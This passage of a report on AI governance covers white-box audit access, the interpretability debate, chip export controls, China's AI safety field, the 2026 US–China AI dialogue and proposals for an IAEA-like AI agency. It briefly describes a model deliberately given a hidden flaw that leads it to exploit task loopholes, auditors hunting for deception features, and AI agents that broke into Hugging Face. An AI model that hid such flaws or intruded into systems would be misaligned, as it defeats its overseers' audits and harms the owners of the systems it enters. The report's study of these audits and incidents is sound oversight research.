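The paper's case for access does not depend on the 26 heads or the 4,096 features, however. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that a developer tried to train away, and attacks that use the model's internals can find failures that people would be very unlikely to find by writing prompts. Both methods worked in 2023, and neither required understanding the model. Several of the paper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access, but the Alignment Research Center's inability to fine-tune GPT-4 had already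 shown that limited access was a real problem.

Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** auditors run their tools through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They could first develop a test on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one.
- **Physical:** auditors work on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.
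- **Legal:** auditors accept confidentiality terms and rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

The interface is the least finished of these. Some internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to rule on disputed requests. The other two mostly adapt existing arrangements, and lawmakers could have started on them in 2023. They could also partly address Schumer's worry about intellectual property, since a few auditors can inspect a model without the public seeing it.

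### Was it the wrong tool?

In 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and found more than 30 million features, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, the company's head. Researchers could also turn a feature up and observe the effect. When they turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that they had labelled the feature correctly.

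Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case a list of 30 million features would cover about 3 per cent of them. If an auditor searched the list for a feature linked to deception and found none, the model might still contain one that isn't on the list.

By April 2025 Anthropic had also traced some of the steps between features, called circuits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. Amodei nevertheless bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. He also thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, which might be before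 the method was reliable.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a paragraph, has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

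This is a strong argument against trying to explain a whole model. An auditor can ask a narrower question, but the GPT-2 circuit was an answer to a very narrow question and still failed to match the model on many individual sentences.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also concluded that the returns from interpretability research had been "roughly nonexistent". They pointed to saliency maps, which supposedly highlight the parts of an image that drove a model's decision, but which barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and the explanation got worse when the task's format changed slightly.

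Anthropic had run a similar check on its one-layer model by shuffling the weights at random. The autoencoder still found features for single words, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. The method had therefore picked up something the model learned in training, which the saliency maps had not.

For an auditor, the most damaging evidence came from Google DeepMind, whose researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. On one practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline. An auditor has little reason to use an elaborate method if a simpler one works better.

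Anthropic planned to use interpretability commercially, and Hendrycks had worked on representation engineering, the alternative he recommended, so both sides had something to gain. Representation engineering measures and adjusts patterns across many neurons without explaining how each part works. It still requires access to the model's internals, so the two sides agree that auditors should be able to study them but disagree about how. For a regulator in 2023, a simpler method with a measured error rate would have been more useful than a deeper one that nobody could yet apply to a large model.

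### What an auditor can rely on

Anthropic tried something closer to an audit in early 2025. One team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as one that might lead it to exploit a loophole in a task. Other teams then had to work out what was wrong. Amodei reports that several succeeded, and that some made good use of interpretability tools.

The main advantage of this design is that somebody knows what flaw was planted. With ordinary models, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the method failed. But Amodei describes only one flawed model, which isn't enough to estimate an error rate. By the formula for repeated trials, even a method that found the flaw in 30 models out of 30 could still miss about 10 per cent of such flaws. Measuring false alarms would also require models without a planted flaw.

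Those two rates determine how informative a result is. Suppose that 5 models in 100 have a certain flaw, and a method catches 90 per cent of flawed models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 flawed ones and 95 sound ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. A clean result would be more informative, since only 5 of the 860 models that passed would have the flaw. These figures are invented, and nobody has established real ones for a frontier model. Even if a method reliably found flaws that researchers had planted, it might not do as well on flaws that arise by accident in training.

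Much of the careful research still uses small models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a "sparse-feature audit" of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentences, three and a half years after the original study. This choice makes scientific sense, partly because the one-word answers are easy to score and there is a large body of earlier work for comparison. But an audit of GPT-2 gives little evidence of how well the method would work on a current commercial model.

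*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026) reports how many connections a circuit needs to reproduce a model's behaviour on one task. For a standard model, 1,000 connections were enough to score 85 per cent, but 90 per cent took 4,000 and 95 per cent took 16,000. A regulator who raised the required score from 85 to 95 per cent would give the auditor 16 times as many connections to explain. A version trained to withstand adversarial inputs needed only 2,000 for 95 per cent. Developers might therefore be able to make models easier to inspect, though one pair of models on one task is weak evidence.

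An auditor with white-box access can already use interpretability to look for leads. If a feature seems linked to deception, the auditor can turn it up or down, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and give another auditor instructions for repeating the experiment. A positive finding of this kind can be valid without a complete explanation of the model. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, and a regulator should not approve a model on that basis.

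In 2025, even Amodei opposed requiring companies to carry out interpretability checks, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted them to disclose how they used interpretability in their pre-release testing. A legislator could have written that duty into a bill in 2023.

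## Who could advise on national security and China?

Some of the questions officials had in 2023 were only partly about machine learning. Defence and intelligence officials wanted to know what a model could add to a weapons programme or a hacking campaign. Senators who liked the idea of licensing wanted to know whether China would overtake the United States while American companies waited for licences. People close to the AI safety field knew a great deal about chips, so the common complaint that the field had hardly anyone who could answer either question is too sweeping on national security. The complaint is closer to the truth on China, although some useful knowledge existed that hadn't reached the officials who needed it.

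### Clearances, weapons and export rules

A security clearance is a government's permission for a named person to see classified information. In the United States, a government agency or contractor has to sponsor the application. Investigators look into the person's finances, travel and foreign contacts, and the process often takes many months. A safety researcher without a clearance could write a good paper on AI and nuclear command, but couldn't read the assessments that officials had read, and those officials couldn't explain which parts of the paper were wrong.

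Officials also needed people who knew how weapons programmes work. The step that stops a real programme may not be the one that looks hardest in a textbook, and somebody who has tracked foreign laboratories for an intelligence agency has a better idea of which chatbot answers would matter. The United States treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone, so a small non-profit could not write an exam on bomb design, give it to GPT-4 and publish the questions and scores. Biology is much more open, which is one reason RAND and OpenAI could publish their biological-risk studies.

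The third need was experience inside the agencies that carry out policy. The Commerce Department writes most American export controls on commercial technology, and the State, Defense and Energy departments help decide on licences. Someone who has worked in these agencies knows which definitions a licensing officer can apply, and how quickly a company will design a product that falls just outside them.

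### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The main rule on chips covered, roughly, any chip that passed a set level of computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and Commerce did not close the gap until October 2023. The gap was a serious mistake, but the rule had at least taken effect, which no American proposal for regulating frontier models had done.

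Several of the officials involved came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, founded it in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Saif Khan argued in CSET papers for controls on chipmaking equipment, then joined the staff of the National Security Council, where Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, ran the technology team. Ben Buchanan also went from CSET to the White House, and later worked on Biden's executive order. Researchers had worked out a policy in detail and then joined the government to help carry it out, which was much better than the field did on licensing.

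It is less clear how far this counts as a success for AI safety. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei, so the idea of using chips as leverage did not begin at CSET. The controls also had a different purpose. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and he was talking about rivalry with China, not accidents in American laboratories. CSET worked on many subjects, and many of its analysts would not have described themselves as AI safety people. The controls are evidence that somebody near the field could write an enforceable rule about hardware, but much weaker evidence on whether anyone could advise a general on a dangerous model.

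RAND came closer to that. It runs research centres for the Pentagon, employs many people with clearances, and has studied nuclear strategy since the 1940s. In July 2022 Matheny, who had a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks, took charge of RAND, one of the few institutions with all three kinds of experience. But he had been there only ten months when Sam Altman testified to the Senate, and RAND's experiment on biological attacks did not start until that summer.

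### A few people and one main donor

Few specialists in AI risk can have had a security clearance, since the hundred or so people working on the governance of catastrophic AI risk in 2022 included philosophers, economists and many non-Americans. The exact number is hard to know because people don't usually advertise their clearances. 80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance* expects that only a small fraction of jobs at think tanks such as CSET and the Center for a New American Security require one. Staff from both, and from the Centre for the Governance of AI, have testified to the commission that advises Congress on China. So experts without a clearance can testify, but they can't check public claims against classified information.

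Matheny, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan all came from a single centre that was four years old when GPT-4 appeared. An expert who joins the government can work on a rule directly, but can no longer draft a bill for a senator or criticise the administration, and someone has to take their place outside government. The field had so few such people that a handful of departures made a difference.

The funding was also concentrated. Open Philanthropy supported CSET, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. In October 2023, Politico reported on Horizon's fellows and their funding. In December, it reported that RAND had helped with Biden's executive order in the same year that Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics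 said one donor with ties to AI companies had too much influence, and that the fellows drew attention away from present harms such as bias. Horizon denied steering its fellows' work on behalf of its donors.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science has paid for experts to work in government since 1973, and Congress likes the free help. The reports don't show that any fellow gave bad advice, but they made it easy to dismiss a proposal by pointing to the person who had paid for it. A field with several large donors would have been less exposed to this. Fellows also met only part of the need for expertise. A fellow could explain to a senator what a licence for a model might cover, which would have helped in May 2023, but very few could say what a foreign weapons laboratory lacked.

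### Who knew about China

80,000 Hours first published guidance on China-related careers in February 2018, so the field had noticed this gap five years before GPT-4. The guide estimates that around 100 people were working full-time on AI coordination between China and the West as of 2021. That figure is an upper limit, based on guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worked on AI governance and that less than a tenth of them worked on China. If the narrower estimate of about a hundred governance specialists is right, a tenth would be ten people.

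The best-known group was Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing whose Chinese name is Anyuan. One of its analysts listed what existed by 2022 in a reply to jskatt's forum question *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advised the Chinese government on AI, had written an article with colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do. They drew on Western books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, admitted that the subject got little attention in China, and recommended that Chinese policymakers study the foreign discussion. Concordia had translated some Western research and organised what it called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The analyst added that many Chinese safety researchers still worked on more conventional topics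 such as robustness.

Western readers could also study the subject from abroad. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) includes a 2018 report on China's AI strategy by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, a 2020 syllabus, and CSET's studies of Chinese state investment funds and laboratories. The list grew out of a six-week discussion group in 2023, when governments were already asking for advice.

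Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a reading list can do little. They warn that the official English version of a Chinese document sometimes differs in meaning from the original, that a machine translation won't show why officials chose a phrase, and that "China" is many agencies and people with different aims. They tell readers who don't know the language or the country to be wary of strong opinions. A Senate aide with a week to prepare a hearing could have done little with that advice except look for a specialist.

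Few specialists could have had both this knowledge of China and a security clearance. According to 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that spending a lot of time in China, or staying in close touch with Chinese nationals, could make an American clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours has also heard that merely visiting might rule a person out of some Western government jobs. An American scholarship for future federal employees lists China among its preferred destinations, so the policy isn't uniform. Still, a student in 2018 who wanted to work on both national security and China had good reason to choose one.

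### A quarrel over a Chinese guideline

In April 2023 the Chinese government published a draft guideline on AI, and some people in the safety field took it as a hopeful sign that Beijing might be worried enough to join a treaty limiting AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of superhuman AI, thought China was as aware of the danger as America had been a decade earlier, and hoped China would support a pause.

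In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous writer living in China, replied that nobody saying this understood the country well. Lao Mein called the guideline a public-relations statement that no one there was discussing, and said people were talking instead about how bad Baidu's chatbot was compared with ChatGPT. Lao Mein added that even if the guideline became law, it would only regulate the data and training of AI inside China, and that a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without wanting fewer nuclear weapons.

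Lao Mein then asked readers to imagine a Chinese scientist explaining the treaty to a friend in the Politburo. The scientist would have to say that some Americans wanted limits on AI and were acting in good faith, while Washington was doing its best to cripple the Chinese AI industry. This was probably the post's most important argument. The chip controls were the field's best claim to expertise on national security, but they made it much harder to win support in Beijing for the field's ideas on cooperation.

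Lao Mein was just as pessimistic about the local safety community. Anyuan was the only significant group, and it worked only on recruiting people to the subject. One other group did technical alignment research, funded by its founder. After more than five years of such efforts, Lao Mein saw "no field" and expected none in another five. Colleagues were not hostile to AI risk. They found it interesting and said they would consider working on it if a company paid well.

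Some readers agreed completely, but others raised objections. One complained that the post made claims about China without linking to a Chinese newspaper or any other evidence, and thought that regulating nuclear power does show something about a country's attitude to nuclear risk. A Westerner who had done business in China argued that many senior leaders were engineers who would take a technical argument seriously, and that the government could act very quickly once it decided to. Another reader, who had left China in 2015, had recently given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety. The interview got more than 100,000 views on WeChat, and the comments were all positive.

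Both sides rely on anecdotes, but some of the claims can now be checked. Lao Mein was wrong to treat the guideline as mere publicity, since binding rules on generative AI took effect in China that same year and required companies to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. The point about treaties holds up better. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) explains that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A rule that protects the state from embarrassing chatbot answers can therefore be translated into English as a rule about "AI safety", and a hopeful reader may think it is about runaway AI.

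### Would regulation have handed the lead to China?

In an interview for Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia recalled that influential people in 2023 described AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China didn't care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. If they were right, any American rule that slowed a company down would help China, so anyone proposing a licence needed a reply to this argument.

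One reply was that China was too far behind for a modest delay to matter. Toner, Ding and Jenny Xiao argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, within weeks of the Senate hearing, noting that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and that Chinese developers depended on foreign research and chips. So the field did have people who could answer the objection. Another reply was that China was regulating its own companies. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because specialists disagree about the effect of the rules, which Wagner and colleagues call a key unresolved debate. Some argue that the rules hold Chinese developers back, while others, such as the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, argue that regulators help them.

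The first reply depends on the size of the lead. A 60-day wait for a permit, as in the Center for AI Policy's bill, would use up about a twelfth of a two-year lead but half of a four-month one. An adviser could have done this calculation for a senator in 2023 without classified information, then recommended rules in proportion to the lead, such as a reporting requirement that causes no delay.

But a public estimate of the lead goes out of date quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) took this as confirmation that China could compete at the frontier, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Senators who had accepted a licence only because China was far behind would have had reason to change their minds within two years. A more durable argument would have been that some rules, such as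 those that protect model weights from theft, help to keep a lead.

### China at Bletchley

In autumn 2023, Britain had to decide whether to include China in its AI Safety Summit. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, invited it. His predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage the leading AI powers. China attended only the first day of the summit.

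A China specialist could advise on such an invitation, including which ministry to approach, which scientists had already written about severe risks, and what the delegates were likely to want. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session and stressed that people must keep control of AI and that developing countries needed more of a say.

Concordia published its first full survey of Chinese AI safety work shortly before the summit, and its founder, Brian Tse, handed it to other participants. Concordia went on to brief more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. Some of the facts in the survey had been available since 2021, but British officials had no single document that collected them until October 2023. Neither Concordia nor anyone at a Western think tank could have told Sunak whether Xi Jinping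 would accept a limit on Chinese AI, and the intelligence agencies probably couldn't have either. Any agreement would also have needed a way to check that both sides were keeping it.

### Chinese safety research since 2023

Concordia's figures contradict Lao Mein's forecast. Concordia counted roughly 130 papers on frontier AI safety with a substantial Chinese contribution, averaging 6 a month for seven months from April 2023 and nearly 15 a month for the next six. It also identified 11 key research groups, most of them in universities. To qualify, a group needed a senior researcher who had guided at least three such papers in about a year. Eight of the groups had a member with a major research honour. By this time, alignment was the most common topic, and a team at Tianjin University was testing models for signs of power-seeking.

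The increase probably exaggerates the change in attitudes. Concordia counted mainly papers about large models, so a researcher who had studied the robustness of small models for years would first appear in the data after switching to studying chatbots. Concordia also exists to promote this work. But it publishes its dataset, and the growth is too large for fashion to explain entirely.

Informal diplomacy grew more slowly. Concordia found eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Some were "Track 2" meetings of private experts, and others were "Track 1.5" meetings, which officials also attend. Only two of the eight focused on frontier safety. Western advisers therefore had few places to learn what their Chinese counterparts thought, and even fewer at the start of 2023, because the number of dialogues grew during that year.

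In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed dozens of people and found that it was a coalition of existing bodies with its address at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. They can speak for China abroad, and the government listens to them, but the association itself doesn't appear to test models. Some of its member institutions do, although the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear.

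The Carnegie study traces part of this back to Bletchley. AI safety became a more respectable subject in Beijing because senior Chinese figures were invited to the summit and some of them signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. That supports Sunak's decision, and it also means that years of translations and lectures had done more to prepare for this change than Lao Mein allowed. The same study also supports Truss's side, because it concludes that the Chinese government's backing probably comes mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions. Interviews can't establish what Chinese leaders would have done without an invitation.

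Official priorities in China have changed less than the research. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that people could lose control of AGI but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks it is unlikely soon. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that regulators were still mainly concerned with information security and political content. It argued that proposals about loss of control would get nowhere, and that joint work against criminals and terrorists using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. A Western adviser could have used that advice in 2023, when the field's most famous message was the extinction statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Concordia launched a new version of its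 platform for monitoring frontier model risks at the same conference.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

By 2026 the two governments were talking directly. On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that chip export controls were not up for discussion. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The dialogue was the first only within the trade talks, since Biden's officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

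The agreement followed during Xi's visit to Washington. The two governments described it differently, though the difference is harmless here. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and planned the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the exchange "in November 2026". Both mentioned a channel for incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement kept to "AI".

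An incident channel needs a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on when to alert each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, much as agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These two definitions would produce very different numbers of alerts. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found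 nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The new agreement is broader but vaguer than Biden and Xi's 2024 commitment to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*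 points out.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The AI safety field had gaps like this in national security in 2023. Closing this one takes people who understand both military command and how models fail, but it doesn't take a breakthrough in AI research.

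The rivalry continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, this time also limiting Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote this Commerce rule. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what relations could bear. He argued that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

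Washington also has trouble deciding who should talk with China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, including the successor to the AI Safety Institute, the National Security Agency and the State Department. None of them is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on releases, or negotiating with China to reduce risk. Beijing has a similar problem. Triolo's technical staff would have to work between these agencies and understand both frontier models and their Chinese counterparts. The people best prepared for that job would have spent years in China, which could make it harder for them to get the clearance.

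## What became of the idea of an international AI agency?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 is a small arrangement between two governments. Since well before ChatGPT, some researchers had wanted a much bigger, permanent international organisation for AI, with many member countries and perhaps its own inspectors. In 2023 the head of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General both backed a version of the idea, but by late 2026 no such agency existed.

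### A proposal from 2018

Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar in New Zealand, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist in Kentucky, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in 2018. They revised the plan in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith 2020). Governments would use the organisation to discuss AI policy and agree on standards, with help from experts in companies and universities. Erdélyi and Goldsmith argued that governments had to be in charge, or the organisation would have little effect on national law. They wanted a neutral country to host it.

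Erdélyi and Goldsmith devoted much of their analysis to the agency's legal form. Governments can set up an organisation by treaty, with fixed members, a permanent staff and binding rules, as they did with the World Trade Organization, or they can meet under an informal understanding and issue guidelines, as the G7 does. Erdélyi and Goldsmith compared the two forms on six points, including how much authority states give up, who controls information, and how quickly states can reach a deal. They thought a strong organisation would probably be necessary in the long run, because countries would gain a lot by breaking the rules and violations would be hard to detect. But they expected states to be reluctant to give up authority over a technology with military uses. A strong version was "off the table" until states agreed on the organisation's purpose and members, so they recommended starting informally.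 The World Trade Organization itself grew out of a looser trade agreement.

By 2020 several other bodies had started work on AI, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought one of them might do the job instead. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a good record of setting standards but would have to find a way to represent other countries. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, included nearly every country but was working only on ethics. They also considered a roundtable in Dubai and the new Global Partnership on AI, whose structure was still unclear.

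Erdélyi and Goldsmith left the organisation's exact purpose, its members and the issues it would regulate to politicians and later research. They offered no charter, voting rules, budget or inspection procedure. A foreign ministry that read the paper in 2023 would have found a good argument for starting informally, but no draft text to send to other governments.

### Forty-nine proposals

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted proposals for new AI bodies by what each body would do: build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate regulation, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or share the benefits of AI. They counted 47 proposals in the first version of their review and 49 in a later one. By a rough count of publication dates, about half came out before ChatGPT. The early proposals included several for agencies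 with real power:

| Year | Proposed body or treaty | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Emerging Technologies Treaty | Have experts judge whether research was dangerous enough that states must regulate or suspend it |
| 2018 | Global watchdog agency | Track projects to build AGI and stop unlawful ones |
| 2019 | UN-backed AI-control agency | Contain AI with powers equivalent to those of a world government |
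| 2019 | International Enforcement Agency | Write safety protocols, backed in extreme cases by force under the UN Security Council |
| 2020 | UN Framework Convention on AI | Create enforceable rules and inspect military AI in particular |
| 2021 | International Artificial Intelligence Agency | Set safety standards, trace "rogue" AI to those responsible, and warn of emergencies |

Maas and Villalobos concluded that "most of the time proposals are vague" about the features an institution would need to work. For example, the proposed mission of the International Enforcement Agency was to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of artificial intelligence to peace, health and prosperity". The founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has almost the same sentence about atomic energy. The IAEA's inspection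 system is much harder to adapt to AI than its mission, which needed only a few words replaced.

### The revival of 2023

In April 2023, a month before Gary Marcus testified to the Senate, he and Anka Reuel called for an International Agency for AI. OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" that spring, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea soon afterwards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The agency OpenAI proposed would have inspected systems, required audits, tested for compliance with safety standards, and restricted how widely companies could deploy a model. The proposal was part of a short blog post, so it left out who would join and what a test would involve.

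Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work among four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would report on the science, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems.
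- An AI Safety Project would supply leading researchers with computing power and models.

Ho and colleagues proposed several institutions, which was more useful to a diplomat than a call for "an IAEA for AI" because a government could support one without accepting the others. But they left open whether the institutions should be new and how to persuade countries to take part. They also expected monitoring between rival powers to be "highly difficult". Only the governance organisation would have resembled the IAEA, and only if it checked compliance.

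### What the IAEA does, and what an AI agency would do

The IAEA's work starts with declarations. A country under full safeguards tells the agency what nuclear material it has, where it keeps the material and the layout of its nuclear plants. For AI, a country could declare its large data centres, its stock of advanced chips and every training run above an agreed size. Biden's executive order asked American companies for some of this information, so designing the forms would have been fairly easy.

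However, a declaration covers only what a country chooses to reveal. In the 1980s Iraq kept its declared material under IAEA inspection while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The programme's size became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared activity. An AI agency would need a similar way to find hidden data centres.

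The next step is material accounting. At each plant, inspectors compare the records with what they can measure:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and sends out 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left, so if inspectors measure 89 kg, 1 kg is missing. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kg could be enough for a bomb, so the missing kilogram would be a concern but not an emergency. The method has limits even for plutonium. A plant that handles 800 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose 8 kg without the loss showing clearly in the accounts, so the IAEA also uses cameras and tamper-proof seals.

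Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because each is a physical object that can only be in one place, and researchers have suggested ways to monitor how chips are used. The formula doesn't work for a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original where it was. The missing amount would then be zero even though a second country had the model.

The threshold is also unstable. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the same were true of plutonium, the amount needed for a bomb would fall from 8 kg to 80 grams within four years. An agency that monitored only the largest training runs would gradually stop detecting models as capable as the ones it was founded to control.

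The IAEA also sends inspectors, who count and weigh nuclear material, check the seals, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. An inspector in a data centre could count the chips, but chips training a dangerous model look the same as chips recommending films. To tell the difference, the inspector would need records of the computation, which could expose trade secrets or military work. Testing the finished model would run into the problems of elicitation, and two rival governments would have to accept the same result.

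The analogy is weakest on who gets inspected. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at sites they volunteer. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect nearly everyone except the two countries that build the most capable models. The IAEA also reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

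To work like the IAEA, an AI agency would have needed ways to locate undeclared data centres, confirm what declared chips had computed without revealing secrets, and test models in a way that rivals trust. None of these methods was ready in 2023. Maas and Villalobos report that one critic of the analogy thought the IAEA's advisory missions were a better model than its safeguards. These missions assess how well a country has prepared to regulate and protect its nuclear sites. An AI version could have advised governments on protecting model weights from theft without needing any of the missing methods.

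### Why governments did not create one

A month before OpenAI's proposal, Muehlhauser deliberately left global institutions off his list of ideas for American policy. He thought the world needed global regulation, but he had not seen a proposal he expected to be "both feasible and effective". The early proposals support his view. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's informal forum was feasible, but it could not have stopped anyone from training a model. Governments would never have adopted an agency with the powers of a world government, even though it might have been effective.

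Muehlhauser preferred that the United States adopt a good policy first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it was doing with the chip controls of October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands did introduce their own controls. This is reasonable evidence that the method works on allies, but no evidence that it works on China, which the controls targeted.

Critics also doubted that an agency could act in time. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in preventing proliferation only after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997. At that pace, an AI agency would take forty years to gain similar powers. Others thought that even if such close inspection were technically possible, it would be prohibitively hard to negotiate. One critic objected to the goal itself because central control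 over frontier models could entrench the companies already ahead.

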